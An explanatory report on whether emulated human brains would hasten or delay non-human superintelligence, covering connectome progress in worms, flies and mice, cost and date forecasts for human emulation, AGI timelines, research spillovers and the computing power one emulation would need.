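# Would emulated human minds speed up or delay the arrival of non-human superintelligence?

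## What are emulated minds, and what would it mean for them to speed up or delay AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would remember, reason and work as the person did. The term also refers to the copy itself, and older writing calls the process "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, found whole-brain models only of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and judged none of them fully accurate.

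The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulated minds since 1994, calls an emulated person who works in the economy an "em". A laboratory with one good em researcher could copy her a thousand times and run the copies faster than any biological researcher could think, which suggests that AI would advance quickly once ems existed. But firms that can hire ems very cheaply may have less reason to pay for AI, and the ems themselves may prefer not to build it.

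### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. For the scan, they envisaged using something like present-day microscopy to image every section of a chemically fixed and sliced brain. Most of the experts they consulted thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.

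Software then has to turn the images into a list of parts. It corrects distortions, traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), identifies each cell's type and estimates how strongly each connection acts. Mathematical models from neuroscience describe how each type of cell changes when signals reach it. The list of parts and these models together make a program. Finally, the program runs on a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth, connected to a simulated or robotic body so that the copy can sense and act.

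The word "emulation" makes a stronger claim than "simulation". Write $x(t)$ for the state of a brain at time $t$. The state changes by a rule $f$, which takes in the present state and the inputs $I$ from outside:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$$

The brain's output is some function of that state. A simulation only has to match the output, while an emulation also has to follow the same rule $f$, allowing for a translation between the brain's states and the computer's. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy behave as the original might have under the same noise.

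This procedure doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the local behaviour of synapses and cells. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic oscillations in the brain, which may bind separate features into one concept. If so, a correct model of the neurons will produce both the oscillations and the binding, even if the modellers don't know why they occur.

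Builders still need some theory to know which data to collect and how to test the result. The approach also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that at some scale well above the atom the finer details stop mattering, much as the exact currents in a computer chip don't matter as long as the bits come out right. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it.

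The timing of AI mostly doesn't depend on the philosophical puzzles about uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success from a bare parts list of the brain up to a copy that is conscious and is the same person as the original. To change the pace of research, a copy only needs to do a job normally done by a human, which by their account requires no strong metaphysical assumption. Such a copy is economically strange because it is also a file. Its owner can save it, duplicate it and run it faster on better hardware, and Hanson noted that each duplicate starts out trained, without the expense of a childhood.

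### De novo AI, brain-like AI and superintelligence

Two other routes lead to machines that think. Engineers can design or train a system without copying any brain, which is called de novo AI and includes today's language models. These models imitate human writing very well, but Schons points out that their internal workings differ from a brain's, so in the vocabulary above they are simulations. Brain-like AI, which many authors call neuromorphic AI, lies between de novo AI and emulation. Its builders borrow principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person's. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) says that brain-like AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more detailed knowledge of it and probably more computing power. A simulation of a generic human brain would fall between brain-like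 AI and emulation.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means de novo or brain-like AI that can do nearly all human mental work. Eth also counts emulations as AGI, which is reasonable but makes it awkward to ask whether emulations would bring AGI sooner.

A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" and observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so such a machine could design better ones. The word "non-human" excludes emulations that are merely fast or numerous. Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster, and an em running at a thousand times human speed would qualify. If that counted here, the arrival of fast ems would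 be the arrival of superintelligence, and there would be no separate event for them to speed up or delay. The boundary blurs once people start to edit emulations. Hanson expected that engineers would eventually merge copies or split off parts of minds, and a sufficiently altered em would be hard to call human.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who discuss emulation and AI often conflate the effect of emulated minds once they exist, the effect of the research that leads to them, and the order in which the technologies arrive.

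Emulation research can affect AI's arrival decades before the first em exists, even if no one ever succeeds in making one. In her 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon named computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as three main inputs to emulation. She added that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Bostrom warned that a push for emulation might produce brain-like AI instead. Emulation research would then have hastened AI, but we would learn nothing about what ems do, because none would exist.

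Whether emulations or AI will arrive first is a forecasting question. Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would come first even if emulation research went quickly, because partial emulations would be enough to build brain-like AI. He still examined at length what would follow if emulation came first. A person can consistently believe that ems would delay AI, that emulation research speeds it up, and that AI will arrive first.

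Much of the literature is about whether AI built by ems, or after ems, would be less dangerous. These arguments rely on premises about timing, which makes them useful here but also easy to misread. Ems might build AI more carefully, but that isn't evidence that they would build it later.

### The comparison and the clocks

Ems speed up AI if non-human superintelligence arrives earlier with them than it would have without them. The comparison is between a world where cheap ems appear on a certain date and a world that is identical on that date, with the same computers, neuroscience and state of AI, but has no ems. Because both worlds have the same neuroscience, the comparison excludes the effects of emulation research.

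Comparing AI progress before and after the first em would not show how ems affected it. Progress might speed up after that date for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper chips, that would also apply in a world without ems.

How much ems could change AI's arrival date depends heavily on when AI would arrive without them. In a talk on his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson extrapolated the past pace of AI software and estimated that reaching human level would take two to four centuries. Against that baseline, ems could bring AI forward by lifetimes. If ordinary AI were five years from superintelligence when the first cheap ems appeared, they could bring it forward by at most five years, but the possible delay would have no such limit. Salamon allowed that a world of emulations could end in a permanent halt to research, so the delay might even be infinite. Average arrival dates can't be usefully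 compared if AI might never arrive, so the chance of arrival by a given year is a better measure.

Whether AI arrives "earlier" also depends on how time is measured. Two of the three measures in use are calendar time, which is time as biological humans count it, and subjective time, which is time as an em experiences it. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Because ems could run at many speeds, using subjective time requires choosing a typical speed.

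The economic clock counts doublings of total output. World output now doubles roughly every fifteen years. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates of the doubling time as 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for a fully industrial society. Today's economy is still a mixture of farming and industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Counting doublings therefore gives a better idea of how much a society has changed than counting years does.

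The same event can come sooner by one measure of time and later by another. As an invented example, suppose that superintelligence would take 30 years without ems and 3 years with them. Suppose also that the em economy doubles every three months and that its researchers run at 1,000 times human speed.

| Time until superintelligence | Without ems | With ems |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 30 years | 3 years |
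| Economic doublings | 2 | 12 |
| Researchers' subjective time | 30 years | 3,000 years |

Ems have brought superintelligence forward by 27 years on the calendar, but delayed it on the economic and subjective clocks. For ems to speed it up on the economic clock too, superintelligence would have to arrive within six months, the time the em economy takes to double twice, and on the subjective clock within eleven days.

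Measured in subjective time, then, almost any world of fast ems delays AI, however soon AI arrives by the calendar. Subjective time is a poor measure of whether AI comes sooner for the people waiting on Earth, but a good measure of how long a single mind could work on the problem beforehand. Salamon used it for the second purpose. She imagined a country four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and noted that a thousandfold speed-up would give it 4,000 years of thinking time within those four calendar years to design safety measures.

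### How the question arose

Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, after nine years in AI research had left him thinking the problem was very hard. He asked what would happen if people could copy brains before anyone could write intelligent software. His answer was mostly about economics, with uploads multiplying, wages falling and total wealth rising. Near the end of the article, he named AI as one of the things that would end the upload era. He thought that era might be long, at least for fast uploads, whose historians would care "little about how many times the earth spins".

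The name "whole brain emulation" came later. Randal Koene recalls in *The Transhumanist Reader* that he coined it on a mailing list in early 2000, because "mind uploading" properly meant the transfer of a mind and he wanted a term for the technique. In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop in Oxford, which Hanson attended, and Sandberg and Bostrom published the resulting roadmap the following year. The organisers left the social and economic consequences of emulation off the agenda, but the roadmap mentions that AI might overtake emulation and that partial results would be useful for building AI.

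Salamon and Carl Shulman brought the two subjects together at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on general AI. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Salamon delivered the talk, but MIRI (2014) credits it to both. Her central claim was that development could not stop at emulation: "if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design AGI faster." Salamon added in the abstract of *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that fast emulations would provide more researcher thinking per unit of computing power. This would favour AI built on deep theory over AI built by brute force, so emulations might change what kind of AI arrives as well as when.

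In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the later change from a world of emulations to one of superintelligent AI the "second transition" and treated it as a danger in its own right. Hanson expanded his essay into a full description of an em society in *The Age of Em* (2016). He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that this age begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs and ends when the economy changes again into something he could not foresee. In this report, the em era ends more specifically when AI outdoes the ems. Eth pointed out that Hanson's description assumes that emulation arrives long before de novo AI otherwise would have, and that the ems do not build AI before their own economy has settled down.

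Two opposed intuitions recur in these works. One is that more researchers mean faster AI. Shulman (2012) applies this to emulations in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, arguing that, given abundant computing power, they could multiply very rapidly, run faster than humans and create successors more capable than themselves.

The other argument is that good enough emulated workers would reduce the need for AI. It comes from a remark in Hanson's 1994 essay that when wages fall, employers use more labour and less of other kinds of capital, so low-wage uploads would work with fewer computers and other aids. Fast uploads would also value computers less because computers would seem slow to them. Hanson was writing about productivity tools in general, but AI that does a worker's job is an extreme example, and its price would have to compete with an upload's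 wage.

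## Are emulations or AI likely to come first?

AI will probably come first. Neuroscientists have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's nervous system, but nobody has built an emulation of any animal that learns as the animal does. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks a human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s if things go well. Forecasts for AGI run from the early 2030s to about 2050. Emulation could come first if AI stalled for decades, or if somebody spent on brain scanning as freely as companies now spend on AI, but there is little sign of either.

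### What scientists have mapped, recorded and simulated

To emulate a brain, scientists need a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its neurons at work in the living animal, and a model that fits the two together. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed all three for five species and found very uneven progress:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Best-known models |
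|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten connectomes | About half | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 70–80%, about once a second | Single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Whole brain, fixed synapses |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | Up to 1 million, near the surface | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
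| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth | About 100, during surgery | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The worm C. elegans is the usual example of the field's slow progress. Its first connectome appeared in 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully. This is partly because a crawling worm bends so much that software loses track of which neuron is which. The connectome also leaves a lot out. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers switched on worm neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often travelled in ways the researchers couldn't have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Even two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

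Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the connectome, and its sign (exciting or inhibiting) from the neurotransmitter. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, yet the model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for a model based on a wiring diagram, but the predictions covered only two well-studied circuits. The model's neurons also all stay silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them, unlike those in a living fly's brain.

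A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for two hours, then imaged the same animal's brain under an electron microscope. They expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Modellers badly want such matched data because it would let them learn how a neuron's shape and connections determine its activity.

To emulate a mouse brain, researchers will have to infer what most of its neurons do from dead tissue, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so of a living mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons at once.

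Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. But the simulation was not a copy of anyone's brain. Schons explains that the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each cell several times fewer synapses than a real one has.

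### Virtual flies in 2026

The start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual fly body and obtained several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. News reports in 2026 gave the impression that people had started to upload flies. The company had published the brain model, which was not new, but had not published the new part, the link between brain and body.

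Most of the doubt concerns that link. The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the company instead matched brain signals to movement patterns already built into the virtual body. The newspaper also reports 91 per cent accuracy in reproducing behaviour, but this appears to be Shiu's earlier result, which concerned predictions about neurons and circuits without a body.

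In September, the journal *Cell* published a better map, the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of manual checking. It includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and the connections through the neck, so researchers can now follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move the legs and wings. Two days after publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, had a simulated fly moving about in the video game Minecraft. 新智元 took this to mean that whole brain emulation was coming within reach of hobbyists.

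The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code behind several of these demonstrations and reported in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the title demonstration, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, admitted that it was overtrained on a single music track and did not work on others.

A lifelike virtual animal can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through an artificial neural network, which they trained by trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training rather than the connectome.

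Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal's brain does. Shiu's circuit predictions are better evidence, because his team compared the effects of silencing particular neurons in the model and in live flies. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years. It would have to make a mouse connectome first or work without one, and the main American public programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

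### Why a copy with fixed synapses cannot learn

Even the best fly models have a limitation that would matter enormously in a human copy. The brain's state $x(t)$, which the rule $f$ carries forward from moment to moment, has a fast part and a slow part. Write $a(t)$ for the electrical activity of the neurons and $w(t)$ for the strengths of the synapses. Each has its own rule:

$$a(t+1) = g(I, a(t), w(t))$$

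$$w(t+1) = h(a(t), w(t), m(t))$$

Here $I$ is again the input from outside, and $m(t)$ is the chemical conditions in the brain, such as dopamine levels. Shiu's model implements a version of $g$ but leaves out $h$, so $w$ never changes, and signals that pass through the simulated brain leave it as it was.

Animals form lasting memories largely by changing $w$. A human copy with fixed synapses could perhaps follow a sentence, because neural activity takes a while to die away, and it could draw on whatever the original person knew. But it would forget a conversation soon after having it. It could keep notes, as some people with severe amnesia do, but it could never get better at using them. This would severely limit its ability to do research that takes months.

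Neuroscientists understand $g$ fairly well and $h$ poorly. Some synapses weaken or recover within a second, others strengthen over hours, and neurons grow and prune connections over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on gene activity and protein production, which most brain models don't represent. They are also very hard to observe. An electron microscope can show every synapse in a piece of tissue, but the tissue must first be killed, fixed and sliced, so researchers can't look at the same synapses a day later. Even for the transparent zebrafish larva, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial datasets on how connections change.

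A slightly wrong $h$ might be worse than none. Fairly small chemical changes caused by drugs, stress or lost sleep alter how people learn and feel. An emulation with errors of similar size could start as a good copy and gradually become a different person, or enter a state that no living brain could. Testers would have to run it for a long time to detect the change.

Schons thinks an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, hormones and similar influences, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

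### When a human emulation might arrive, and what it would cost

Schons bases his dates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years if about $100 million is invested. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation would cost around $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s.

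He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. By his estimate, the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50. That would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s.

Much of Schons's optimism comes from the falling price of connectomes. After a computer traces the neurons through millions of images, people have to correct its mistakes, and this proofreading has been by far the most laborious step. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, whereas a mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough for the whole job, although elsewhere in his essay he puts the cost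 of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

AI accounts for a good part of the difference. Google's neuron-tracing software PATHFINDER, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, cuts the human work about eightyfold. Tissue preparation has also improved. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells until even synapses are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. The research organisation E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, so that software can tell neighbours apart.

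A human connectome is still a long way off. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require lowering that to one cent. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. His budget of tens of billions for an entire emulation therefore depends on further large savings.

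The late-2040s date is also for something less than an em. Schons expects modellers to pool data from many brains to produce a generic human brain, without any particular person's memories or personality. Unlike Hanson's ems, which are already trained, a generic brain might know nothing useful and need years of education, assuming its builders had got the learning rules right. Emulating a particular scientist would be a further step, for which Schons gives no date.

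In a May 2026 article, Allen Institute staff also put human emulation a few decades away. This isn't independent confirmation, since the article is about the 2025 report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-authored. But the people with the most reason to be enthusiastic about emulation don't claim it is close. By their count, fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly.

### Forecasts for AGI

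Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a demanding definition: AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist by 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The date by which AGI is as likely as not to exist would be somewhat later, because it might not arrive this century.

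Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect general AI sooner. In July 2026 their combined forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Metaculus defines this by a set of tests that include a long adversarial conversation and the assembly of a complicated model car. The tests therefore require some physical skill, but the system does not have to outperform humans in every profession. A weaker version of the question, without the robotics, had a forecast of August 2028.

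AI is more likely to come first on both the Metaculus forecast and the expert panel's, though by much less on the panel's. If the Metaculus forecasters are roughly right, AGI will arrive at about the time scientists hope to finish emulating a fly. The panel's median forecast of 2050 is near Schons's date for emulating a human brain, but his date is an optimistic one for a generic brain, and it depends on work on smaller animals succeeding first. The panel was also forecasting an unusually strong form of AGI, and software that could do nearly all human mental work at an ordinary professional standard would come sooner.

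Hanson is the best-known dissenter, arguing that emulations will come first. He extrapolated from AI's past pace that AI software would need another two to four centuries. If that is right, emulations would come first even on Schons's slowest schedule. But both parts of his argument have weakened. He made the extrapolation before today's language models existed, and AI has since taken on a wide range of mental work within a few years. He also argued that engineers could port a brain knowing only how its cells behave locally, but even that knowledge is hard to get. Forty years after the worm's connectome appeared, scientists still lack many of the local rules for its 300 neurons.

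He could still be right about which comes first. A long halt to AI research, for technical or political reasons, would allow the decades needed to develop emulation.

### How emulation research could produce AI first

Another reason to expect AI first, even if emulation research goes very well, is that AI developers could use partial results from that research. Suppose a government funds a serious programme to emulate a human brain. Over the years, its scientists build faster scanners, order specialised computers, and work out how various types of neuron respond and learn. Salamon argued that each of these is also an input to brain-like AI. The scientists need all of them, at high accuracy, before they have a working emulation, while an AI company reading their papers needs only the ideas that improve its products.

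The company can also tolerate much more error. Getting one hormone wrong may make the programme's emulated person ill, but the company can leave that hormone out and train its system until it works. So the research should be good enough for brain-like AI before it is good enough for emulation, which is the outcome Bostrom warned of.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the fly's visual system that gives some idea of such a hybrid. Its makers took the pattern of connections from electron microscope data and extended it to about 45,000 neurons. They did not know the strength of each type of synapse or how quickly each type of neuron responded. Instead of measuring these, they trained the network to detect motion in film clips, using ordinary AI training methods. The network learned the task, and many of its neurons came to respond as the fly's do.

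AI engineers might most want to borrow the brain's learning rules, because people learn many things from far fewer examples than language models need. Nobody can build a useful em without these rules either. The Allen Institute article mentions better learning efficiency and lower energy use among the possible benefits of emulation research for AI. Discovering the rules would remove the last major scientific obstacle to emulation, but if they turn out to be useful in machines, it is also the discovery most likely to put AI ahead.

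This is a good argument that partial success would be enough for brain-like AI, provided that brains contain tricks AI engineers lack and can't easily find. The record so far gives only weak support for that condition. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, owe something to studies of the visual cortex, but the transformer, on which language models rely, came out of engineering, as did most of the methods for training it. The digital sphinx also suggests some caution, because a trained network made the fly walk with a connectome from the wrong animal. An engineer who wanted a walking machine could therefore have done without the connectome.

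A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that neuroscience is responsible for 3 per cent of current progress in AI, and that the world spends about $1.5 billion a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. An extra $100 million for emulation would then be about 7 per cent of a year's spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent of a year, so the money would bring AI forward by less than a day:

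$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

Both inputs are guesses. Using 1 per cent and 5 per cent gives about four hours, and using 10 per cent for each gives nearly four days. Neither result seems large enough to justify serious worry about funding a few fly connectomes.

The calculation is much less reassuring for a programme large enough to succeed. A human emulation might cost $30 billion, which is 300 times as much, and the same arithmetic gives seven or eight months. The formula isn't reliable at that size, because the programme would dwarf the rest of the field and change what neuroscientists work on. The outcomes are also probably lopsided, which an average doesn't show. Most neuroscience does nothing for AI, but one discovery about learning could save years. If each decade had a one-in-five chance of a discovery that saved AI researchers five years, neuroscience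 would save them an average of one year per decade, but nothing in most decades.

The spillover from hardware seems smaller. AI companies already buy far more advanced chips than any emulation project, so emulation is more likely to benefit from their purchases than AI is to benefit from emulation's. At the moment, AI software also helps emulation more than emulation research helps AI. PATHFINDER, an AI product, speeds up brain mapping, but no connectome has comparably sped up a leading AI model.

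### Emulation after AGI

If AGI arrives first, it could help build emulations. It might take over all the proofreading, design better experiments and write the simulation software. Reviewers of the human sample in the 2025 report spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron, and at that rate the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours.

The laboratory work would still take time. Schons doubts that AI would shorten the whole process dramatically, because the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps and chemistry limits the speed of many of them. Going through the steps in order gives an estimate of the minimum time.

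The AGI would first need better rules for how neurons change. To get them, it could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and chemically preserve and examine them at different times. Cultured neurons take roughly one to three months to mature, and growing more dishes at once doesn't shorten that. Simulating synapses molecule by molecule could replace some of these experiments, but for now it costs far more than growing the cells.

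An emulation project would then need to test the complete process on a mouse, probably several. Scanning destroys the brain, so technicians who later learned that they should have stained for one more protein could not rescan the same brain. A cautious team would want to watch an emulated mouse learn and remember for some time before risking a person, and might insist on testing a monkey too.

Only then would the human scan begin. Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue takes weeks, and the imaging time depends on how many microscopes are available. One team in the 2025 report took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with expansion microscopy, in enough detail to trace its wiring. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope at that speed would need nearly 900,000 years. Another microscope design in the report collects data about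 56 times faster, but not yet at sufficient resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer detail, the job would take 16,000 microscopes one year, or 64,000 three months. At the current price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 would cost roughly $3–4 billion. A rich country could afford that, but the microscopes would still have to be manufactured.

If everything worked the first time, these steps might take about six months. A year or more is more realistic, and a serious mistake with the mouse or the human scan would add months. A superintelligence might find a shortcut, but it would still have to extract the details of more than a hundred trillion synapses from about a litre of soft tissue.

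Ems that came a year after AGI could still affect the arrival of superintelligence if getting from AGI to superintelligence took more than a year. But AGI would already have transformed the research they were joining, and each em would have to contribute enough to justify the large datacentre it would probably need. Ems would be more likely to matter if governments stopped AI development at AGI and kept it stopped while brains were being scanned.

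## How much research labour could emulations supply?

The first emulations would probably supply very little research labour. On present hardware, one emulation would occupy about 20,000 AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, so a human researcher would be far cheaper. All the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. The society of emulations that Hanson describes has trillions of minds, most of them thinking a thousand times faster than people. Reaching that scale would require vastly cheaper hardware, so the supply of labour depends heavily on how much computing power exists by the time neuroscience is advanced enough to make emulations.

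### Getting more work out of one brain

Hanson expects employers to train one em for a job and then make as many copies as their hardware can run, so they would pay for the training only once. They could also copy whole teams, so a laboratory could staff a new project in a day with people who already work well together.

An employer could also run an em faster. Hanson thinks the hardware cost of an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. If so, one em at ten times human speed costs about as much as ten at human speed and does the same total hours of thinking. The fast em is better at work where each step depends on the last, such as a long proof, and it doesn't spend time coordinating as a team of ten would. But running an em faster doesn't make its experiments finish sooner. To an em at 1,000 times human speed, a computer run that takes a day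 lasts nearly three years.

Employers would also be selective about whom they copied. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson predicted that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Employers could select again during training, by teaching many copies in different ways and duplicating only the one that turned out best.

It's hard to know how much selection would add. Some scientists publish a hundred times as much as their colleagues, but part of that output comes from luck and from entering the right field at the right moment, and a scan wouldn't capture either. Hanson argues that young copies of a star scientist would publish far less than the star if they worked in other fields. Ability in pure mathematics seems to vary enormously between people, but he thinks pure mathematics contributes little to innovation.

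Finally, an em need never be tired. A person with a forty-hour week works less than a quarter of the time. A laboratory could save an em when it was well rested, run a copy until it tired, delete that copy and start again from the saved file. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most em work, often in tasks of about a subjective hour. He expects ems to think of a spur's end as forgetting an afternoon rather than as death, and estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

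The drawback is that a spur's experience disappears with it, apart from whatever it writes down. Spurs would therefore be better at checking a proof or finding a bug than at slowly building up the judgement that a long research project needs. They might, however, require a less exact understanding of neuroscience. If the rules for how synapses change were slightly wrong, an em's behaviour might drift badly over a year, but it could still do a good hour's work.

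Running more emulations, or running them faster, takes more hardware. Choosing the most capable people to emulate and using rested copies gets more work from the same hardware, but these gains are limited, so a very large supply of emulated labour requires a very large supply of computing power.

### Computing power for one brain

Estimates of that computing power vary widely, mostly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical step such as an addition. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap ran from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP per second. AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, reports that participants in the roadmap's workshop found three levels of detail most plausible, which would require $10^{18}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP per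 second.

The choice of emulation level shifts the expected date by decades. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* also lists the earliest years in which the roadmap expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for each level. With supercomputers, the year was 2019 for the simplest of the three levels and 2044 for the most detailed. With commodity computers, it was 2042 and 2087.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arrived at much lower numbers after consulting more than 30 experts. He thinks $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. The software could work in any way and wouldn't have to contain anybody's memories. His estimates therefore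 apply better to AI than to ems, which have to reproduce the brain's own way of doing things, however inefficient.

| What the computer has to do | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Match the brain's performance by any method | $10^{13}$–$10^{17}$ |
| Emulate simple spiking neurons (2008) | $10^{18}$ |
| Emulate neurons in five segments, with synapses that tire and recover (2025) | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
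| Emulate the electrical behaviour of cells in detail (2008) | $10^{22}$ |
| Emulate the cells' chemistry as well (2008) | $10^{25}$ |

The 2025 figure comes from the more detailed of two examples that Zanichelli and colleagues give. They call this example only moderately complex, and it leaves out long-term learning, but it is still a useful starting point for estimating a price.

### From computing power to a price

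Synapses account for 98 per cent of the $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them, and the simplest program updates every one 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so at least 99.9 per cent of these updates are wasted on synapses where no signal has arrived.

An event-driven program leaves a synapse alone until a signal reaches it, and then works out in one step how far the synapse has recovered since the last signal. Together with less precise arithmetic, this could reduce the requirement to about $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, even with long-term learning put back in. About 5,000 H100s could manage that. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and people often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents".)

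The computer also has to store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. With learning included, this takes about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. Using less precise numbers reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it to 2 or a little less. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so even at that size the em needs 20,000 to 25,000 chips just to hold its synapses. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour.

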